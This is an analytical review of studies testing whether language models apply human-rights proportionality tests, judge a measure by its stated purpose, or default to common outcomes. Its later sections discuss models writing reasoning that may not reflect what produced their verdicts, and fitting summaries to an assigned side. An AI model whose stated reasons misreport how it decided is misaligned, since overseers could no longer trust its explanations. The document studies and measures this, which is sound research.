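Gradoni makes a broader case for such systems. He argues that balancing has no agreed units, and that attempts to express it in formal logic have left the decision outside the logic. A court can still justify its choice in language that others find convincing. Language models are good at producing such language, so he thinks the indeterminacy of balancing makes it a suitable task for them, even though it seems to rule out automation. He doesn't think the models' hidden workings matter much, because judges also deliberate in secret. Albie Sachs, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional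 Court, admitted that his calm written judgments concealed an agitated process.

The objection is that a model can write that a harm outweighs a benefit without having weighed anything. At a conference at the European Court of Human Rights, one of its judges said that AI lacked the "human touch", and much of the audience nodded. Gradoni replies that a machine should be compared with a court, which also works through set phrases and procedures, rather than with an individual's sense of justice. But he accepts that models know the world only through text, and that nobody can yet say exactly what human experience contributes to a moral decision. He thinks it would be reckless to do without that experience, so Orthos writes the arguments and leaves the decision to a person.

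Having adjudicators choose between model-drafted rulings is a good answer to the fear that machines will decide cases, but the reasons in the chosen draft may not be the adjudicator's own. An adjudicator might rule for the user simply because the removal felt excessive, and the user would then receive four steps of argument that played no part in the decision. Sachs may have tidied up his judgments, but he had also made the decisions. Gradoni would allow adjudicators to edit the text, though thorough editing would use up much of the time the system is supposed to save. On the other hand, an adjudicator who reads the best case for each side may be less likely to overlook one of them. The trial could not test this because its adjudicators did not choose between the drafts.

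### ChatGPT as a moderator in 2024

In *ChatGPT, can you solve the content moderation dilemma?*, Vargas Penagos (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Facebook should remove statements from ten European Court of Human Rights cases. The court had protected the speech in five of the cases and accepted the sanction in the other five.

GPT-4 marked 70% of the statements for removal when the prompt contained only Facebook's hate-speech policy, and 90% when the prompt also included the court's principles on hate speech. It marked 47% when the prompt combined several human-rights texts with Facebook's exception for newsworthy content, and 55% when Vargas Penagos added to that prompt the court's full principles on what is "necessary in a democratic society". The last two figures apparently come from only 17 and 29 answers, so the difference between them means little. But the large differences across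 the prompts suggest that applying human-rights standards can raise or lower the share of statements a model marks for removal, depending on which standards the prompt contains.

Both models had particular trouble with *Jersild v. Denmark* (1994), in which the court protected a journalist who broadcast an interview with members of a racist group. Whenever the models gave an answer, they marked the interview for removal. A customised version of ChatGPT was given the court's Article 10 guide and hate speech factsheet, along with Facebook's rules. It kept the interview once the prompt explained who was speaking. In one explanation it cited the *Jersild* judgment, so it may have looked up or remembered the answer. It also cited *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) as a reason to restrict Perinçek's denial of the Armenian genocide, although that judgment protected his statements.

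The court's outcomes are an imperfect standard for grading the models, as Vargas Penagos acknowledges. The court was reviewing penalties imposed by states, and a platform may sometimes remove speech that a state may not punish. Both models are now several generations old, so the test is mostly of historical interest.

### GPT-4 on Italian bioethics cases

Bignotti and Camassa (2024), in *Legal Minds, Algorithmic Decisions*, measured which side's arguments a model's own arguments resembled. They chose 17 rulings by Italy's Constitutional Court, from 1975 to 2023, on questions such as whether the law may restrict fertility treatment to heterosexual couples. In each case an applicant challenged a law, which the State usually defended.

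The researchers first had GPT-4 Turbo extract each party's arguments from the ruling, article by article. In a separate prompt, they gave it a description of the case without the verdict and asked for its own argument, five times per case. A program then converted every argument into a list of numbers, or vector. The distance between two arguments A and B was

d = 1 − (A · B) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so d is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Existing programs didn't separate opposing legal arguments well enough, so the researchers labelled pairs of arguments as agreeing or opposing and trained the program to move opposing ones further apart.

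The table gives the average distance between GPT-4's arguments and those of each party. Lower numbers mean greater similarity.

| Court's decision on the challenge | Applicant | Court | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0.242 | 0.530 | 0.655 |
| Inadmissible | 0.273 | 0.523 | 0.663 |
| Partly upheld | 0.187 | 0.276 | 0.649 |
| Upheld | 0.154 | 0.171 | 0.685 |

GPT-4 argued much like the applicant even when the court rejected the challenge. The order of the three parties stayed the same in all five repetitions, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain the result. Bignotti and Camassa infer a progressive bias and suggest the training data as a likely source.

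The researchers also read GPT-4's arguments and found that it often ignored competing values. On embryo research, it did not weigh the protection of embryos against the value of scientific knowledge. On surrogacy, it seemed not to consider possible harms, although in one of the cases the State had defended the ban as protecting the dignity of surrogate mothers. In terms of Alexy's weight formula, GPT-4 assessed the principle in the numerator but not the competing principle in the denominator.

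The prompt accounts for at least some of this. The researchers asked GPT-4 for an argument that could influence the court and told it to mention the parties' opinions only if they supported that argument. A lawyer with those instructions might also leave out the other side. The results barely changed when the researchers shortened the case descriptions to keep out the parties' views, but the shorter versions still included the challenger's wording of the constitutional question without the State's reply. Because the applicants usually took the more progressive position, the experiment also can't distinguish a progressive leaning from a tendency to side with whoever challenges a law.

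Nobody appears to have repeated the Italian experiment with a later model. The closest evidence is *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which had models vote on 1,749 US Supreme Court cases from 2006 onwards. Most models agreed about equally often with Democratic and Republican appointees. This is weak evidence against a progressive leaning, because the justices were unanimous or nearly unanimous in many of the cases. In the Article 10 study by Raina and colleagues, GPT-5.4 tended to predict violations, which also favours the person claiming a right. Orthos shows that a newer model can write the case against the claimant when told to. It is unclear whether such a model would give that case proper weight without the instruction.

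### Answer keys and missing controls

| Trial | Standard for comparison | Both sides' arguments in the prompt? | Necessity and balancing scored separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradoni and Magnini | One researcher's ratings | No, the model composed them from the facts | No, one mark for the whole test |
| Vargas Penagos | Strasbourg outcomes | No, mainly the disputed statements | No, only removal or not |
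| Bignotti and Camassa | Similarity to three parties | Only in part | No, compared by constitutional article |

The one-sidedness doesn't always favour rights. GPT-4 argued for people who challenged Italian laws, but it also marked a good deal of protected speech for removal. In both trials the prompt gave more space to one side: the challenger's question in Italy and Facebook's policy in the moderation test. Models may simply favour the side whose case is in the prompt. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer design, in which the prompt gives a model judge the facts, the legal issue and an argument from each side.

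These disputes exposed problems that exam questions with a fixed answer rarely expose. A model had to notice that the file lacked a crucial fact, separate a suspension from the removal behind it, or recognise that one side had no case. But none of the trials changed just one relevant fact to see whether the finding on necessity changed with it. In the TikTok case, for example, a researcher could add that a warning label had already failed to protect vulnerable viewers. Orthos could not show whether this changes the verdict, because its instructions fix the winner of each ruling in advance. The test would require a model to decide the case itself, with and without the added fact.

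## Whether models apply the test or judge the stated purpose

A model that decides a case for itself may still not really assess whether restricting a right was necessary. It may base its decision only on the stated purpose, meaning the reason given by the party restricting the right.

A model that makes this mistake uses its judgment of the aim to decide necessity and balancing as well. Its verdicts change when someone describes the same aim more attractively, and they change too little when the measure becomes broader or a milder alternative becomes available. For example, it might reject the city's three-month ban on demonstrations when the council cites "public order" but approve it when the council wants families to "walk through their own city without fear", even though the march, the ban and the police advice are the same. The mistake can also hurt the state, if the model rejects a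 modest limit on a march's route because the purpose is dully worded.

A single answer may not reveal the problem. Under the heading "necessity", the model might write that the ban is needed because safety is vital, but this only explains why the aim is important. To assess necessity, the model would have to compare the ban with limits on route and time.

### Why an accepted aim settles so little

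In *Merabishvili v. Georgia* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights said that governments have "a relatively easy task" in persuading it that they pursued a legitimate aim, even when the applicant argues cogently that the real purpose was something else. The court cited only four judgments in which it had found a violation purely because there was no legitimate aim. If a government names several aims and the court accepts just one, the court goes on to assess necessity against that aim.

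This leniency does little harm because the court's "real focus" is on whether the restriction is necessary to achieve the aim it has accepted.

The European Court of Human Rights accepts the government's stated aim in nearly all its judgments, including the many that find a violation. A model trained on those judgments would therefore have little reason to learn that a legitimate aim is enough to justify a measure. If models do judge by purpose, they more likely learned this from other text, in which people tend to approve of measures with good aims.

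### Hidden purposes and Article 18

The necessity test guards against measures that a sincere purpose doesn't require. It is less suited to detecting measures that look justified but serve a hidden purpose, which Article 18 forbids. An applicant must invoke Article 18 together with another right, but a state can violate Article 18 without violating that other right.

Authorities often have several motives. *Merabishvili* established the predominant-purpose test for such cases, which Strasbourg Observers (2017) called an entirely new standard. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026) breaks it into three questions:

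1. Did the authorities restrict the right for a purpose that the Convention does not allow?
2. Did they also pursue a purpose that it does allow?
3. If they did both, which purpose was predominant?

Authorities violate Article 18 if the permitted purpose was "simply a cover", but not if it was their main purpose and they merely hoped for some further advantage. The court considers all the circumstances, including how reprehensible the hidden purpose is. It requires proof beyond reasonable doubt but may infer the purpose from circumstantial evidence. In some earlier judgments, it had demanded direct and incontrovertible proof.

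Merabishvili was a Georgian opposition politician whom a court had placed in pre-trial detention in May 2013. The Strasbourg court accepted that the authorities had detained him on a reasonable suspicion of crime, and it did not find that their main purpose was to remove him from politics. But one night that December, officials secretly took him from his cell to the chief prosecutor, who offered to release him in return for information about a former president's bank accounts and the death of another politician, Zhvania. By then the original reasons for detaining him had weakened. The court held that getting this information had become the predominant purpose of his detention, and found a violation of Article 18 by nine votes to eight. Three of the nine judges in the majority rejected the new predominant-purpose test because they considered a political motive abusive in itself.

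A government can also use an admirable official purpose to hide a different one. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 18* page, the government in *Sytnyk v. Ukraine* (2025) said it had prosecuted the applicant to prevent corruption, but the court found that the predominant purpose was to attack his moral and professional integrity.

A model that ignored purpose would therefore also get the law wrong. If the city council sincerely wants safety, the ban fails on necessity and Article 18 gives no further ground against it. If leaked minutes show that the mayor wanted to stop opposition rallies before an election, even modest limits on marches could be unlawful. The model's verdict should change with evidence about the real purpose, but not with how attractively the council words its stated purpose.

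### Three explanations for the same answer

A model may follow the steps and base its verdict on its findings about necessity and balancing. It may react to the stated purpose instead. Or it may default to the outcome it has seen most often in such cases and then write the steps to fit. All three can produce the same judgment under the same four headings, but the model would respond differently to a change in the case depending on which it was doing.

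| Explanation | More appealing wording of the same aim | Narrower measure | Evidence that milder measures have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the steps | Almost no change | More approval | More approval |
| Reacts to the purpose | More approval | Little change | Little change |
| Defaults to a usual outcome | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Published results give some support both to the view that models apply the test and to the view that they judge the stated purpose. All eleven models tested by Samway and colleagues accepted minor restrictions more readily than severe ones. A model that follows the steps of the test should do this, but a general tendency to reject harsh measures would have the same effect. The models also accepted restrictions more readily after natural disasters, which suggests that they react to purpose, but a disaster also changes the facts. When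 Hwang and colleagues retold Supreme Court cases to emphasise a value such as security, many decisions changed. Chun and Elkins's emotional stories changed almost no decisions where a fixed rule applied.

Defaulting best fits the results of the Article 10 study by Raina and colleagues, in which GPT-5.4 wrote out the steps but predicted outcomes hardly better than always choosing the most common one. A simple preference for good purposes fits less well, because the model predicted a violation in *Tergek* even though prison security is a respectable aim. This evidence is thin, since a model that followed the steps but weighed the facts differently from the court could have made the same predictions. Engel and colleagues found that stating the test barely changed accuracy, which is equally consistent with following the steps and with defaulting.

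### Breaking a rule's text or its purpose

The closest evidence on how models treat purpose comes from experiments on everyday rules. Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight psychological studies with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. GPT-4's answers were the most like people's, but the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people.

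Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan followed up the part about rules in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (2025) and extended the work in August 2026. In one of their cases, a flat has a rule against shoes to keep the floor clean. A visitor in dirty boots breaks both the text of the rule and its purpose. A visitor in brand-new shoes breaks only the text, one with filthy bare feet breaks only the purpose, and one with clean bare feet breaks neither.

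The original cases were already online, so models might have memorised people's answers to them. The researchers therefore wrote matching new cases. They gave either the old or the new set to 115 people and to four models whose training data ended before the new cases appeared. Text and purpose both influenced every model. On the new cases, violating the text had an effect of 2.6 to 3.5 points on a seven-point scale, depending on the model, and violating the purpose had an effect of 2.4 to 3.2 points. Four newer and smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, also responded to both, but more strongly to text.

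Models differed widely in a yes-or-no version. When told to reflect before answering, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 98% of cases that broke only the text and 24% of those that broke only the purpose. Gemini Pro 1.5 found one in 70% and 49%, respectively.

These models evidently did not let purpose override everything else, but the result applies only partly to human-rights law. The text "no shoes" is clear enough to outweigh an appeal to purpose, whereas "necessary in a democratic society" leaves much more to judgment. The purpose in these cases also belongs to the rule, and lawyers properly use it to interpret that rule, while the government's purpose in a proportionality case is part of a justification that the court has to check. The experiments also did not vary how appealing the purpose was, so they can't show whether a better-sounding reason would have changed the answers.

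### Whether the written reasons reflect the decision

Reading a model's reasoning would be a quick way to check whether it applied the test if the reasoning were faithful, meaning that it reflected what actually produced the answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of how 13 models explain their choices in moral dilemmas, treats faithfulness as a separate question from whether the choices are acceptable. It cites earlier studies which suggest that models can write convincing reasoning by completing familiar patterns. Proportionality judgments follow a very familiar pattern, so a model might write a convincing one without applying the test.

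Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing part of the prompt and, if the answer changes, checking whether the explanation mentions the edit. If the model's ruling on the city's ban changes from "unlawful" to "lawful" because the council now talks about families, but the written judgment discusses only police numbers, the judgment omits the reason for the change. This method can expose an unfaithful explanation but can't prove that one is faithful, because the model may mention the new wording without having relied on it.

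Nunes and colleagues tested five models available in July 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at low, medium and high reasoning effort. For most of them, extra reasoning made no detectable difference to whether they found that someone had broken a rule. At higher effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the rule's text somewhat less weight (the effect fell from 0.79 to 0.69), and the open model GPT-OSS also changed its answers.

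The researchers conclude that models apply rules fluently, as competent people do, without having to work through the steps. That is a reasonable reading of the cases about shoes in a flat. It also means the verdict was mostly available before the long reasoning began, as the defaulting explanation would predict. Proportionality may be different, because comparing a ban with several alternatives takes more work than checking for shoes. Running the same effort settings on necessity cases would show whether additional reasoning changes anything there.

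Nunes and colleagues also examined a small sample of the models' intermediate reasoning, which tended to discuss the rule's text even in cases where only the purpose had been violated, and seldom mentioned the purpose. Purpose clearly influenced the verdicts overall, so the reasoning may have left out a factor that affected them. But the researchers ran only three extra rounds for each model and effort level, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed its reasoning for just 3 of 24 answers at high effort. They also don't report which verdict followed each piece of reasoning, and a model that discussed only the text and then found no violation would have been consistent.

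Raina and colleagues declined to grade the summaries of GPT-5.4's hidden reasoning, because those might not be faithful either.

Models can select material to suit one side. Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 70B summarise 200 Swiss Federal Supreme Court decisions as a judge, a prosecutor, a lawyer for one of the parties, or with no role. The summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when the prompt included instructions to be balanced. In a preliminary test, a grader model scored o1's summaries for bias from 0 to 10, based on what they left out compared with an expert's summary. Summaries written as a lawyer scored about half a point higher than those written as a judge.

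The difference is small, and the scale is doubtful because even the supposedly impartial judge scored 6.5. The prompts also told the lawyers to argue for their clients. The study therefore shows that a model can fit a court's reasoning to a position it is given, but not that models do this when nobody has assigned them a side. A model would need this ability to choose an outcome first and write the steps of the test afterwards.

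### An experiment that would decide

None of these experiments changed only the reason a government gives for a restriction. Samway and colleagues varied the emergency, Hwang and colleagues varied the value that the retelling emphasised, and Nunes and colleagues varied whether someone's conduct defeated a rule's purpose. It is unclear whether anyone has varied the stated reason alone, but doing so would take few resources.

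The researcher would write two descriptions of the same legitimate aim, one neutral and one appealing, and pair each with a narrow and a sweeping measure. For the city, the neutral description could be "to protect public safety in the centre", and the appealing one "so that everyone can feel safe in the heart of our city". The narrow measure would limit the route and time of marches for three months, and the sweeping one would ban all demonstrations for the same period. The researcher would then ask the model whether a court would uphold the measure in each case. The approval rates below are invented to illustrate possible results.

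| Measure | Wording of the aim | Model that follows the steps | Model that judges the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on route and time | Neutral | 80% | 30% |
| Limits on route and time | Appealing | 82% | 85% |
| Total ban | Neutral | 12% | 20% |
| Total ban | Appealing | 15% | 75% |

The effect of the wording is the average rise in approval from neutral to appealing. The effect of the measure is the average rise from the total ban to the limits on route and time. For the model that follows the steps, they are

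wording: [(82 − 80) + (15 − 12)] / 2 = 2.5 points

measure: [(80 − 12) + (82 − 15)] / 2 = 67.5 points

For the model that judges the purpose, they are

wording: [(85 − 30) + (75 − 20)] / 2 = 55 points

measure: [(30 − 20) + (85 − 75)] / 2 = 10 points

The second model approves a total ban described attractively 75% of the time, but approves limits on route and time described plainly only 30% of the time. No reading of the proportionality test could justify that. If a model defaulted to one outcome, neither the description nor the severity of the restriction would have much effect on its answers.

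The city's case alone would not be enough, since a model might treat demonstrations differently from other subjects. With 200 different disputes for each of the four combinations, the margin of error on the wording effect would be about 5 points. That is easily small enough to detect an effect of 55 points, but too large to distinguish an effect of 2.5 points from zero.

A large effect of the measure would still not prove that the model had tested necessity, because a model that rejected every sweeping restriction would produce the same numbers. The researcher should therefore add a version in which limits on route and time have already failed to prevent violence. A model that tests necessity should approve the total ban more often in this version. If approval stays at 12%, the model is probably responding to the severity of the ban without taking the alternatives into account.

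It would also help to record the model's finding at each step. The appealing wording might change the verdict but not the necessity finding, so the written steps wouldn't support the result. Or it might lead the model to find, contrary to the police evidence, that milder measures would fail. The second error is harder to notice because the judgment would look consistent.

### Keeping the aim equally important

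The two wordings must describe equally important aims, because importance is a legitimate factor in balancing. In Alexy's weight formula, a moderate interference scores 2. If the other values are 1, a light benefit (1) gives 2 / 1 = 2, and the right prevails. A serious benefit (4) gives 2 / 4 = 0.5, and the aim prevails. If the neutral version of the city's case mentioned litter and scuffles while the appealing one mentioned children in hospital, a model that sided with the city only in the appealing version might be applying the test correctly.

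The facts about the danger should therefore be identical in both versions, including the number of people injured and the police estimate of what would happen without the measure. Lawyers who have not seen the measure could rate the importance of each aim, and the researcher could discard pairs with different ratings. Careful drafting alone is not enough, because Nunes and colleagues tried to match their new cases to the old ones, yet both people and models gave the text less weight in the new set, for reasons the researchers could not identify. A plain paraphrase of the neutral version would show how much approval varies when the wording changes but the aim sounds no better.

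Both versions should also make clear that the council is sincere. Otherwise, a model might reasonably treat the appealing wording as a cover for another purpose. A separate test based on *Merabishvili* could then vary sincerity by adding or removing the night-time meeting with the prosecutor while keeping the charges and the official reason for detention the same. In that test, the model's finding on Article 18 should change.
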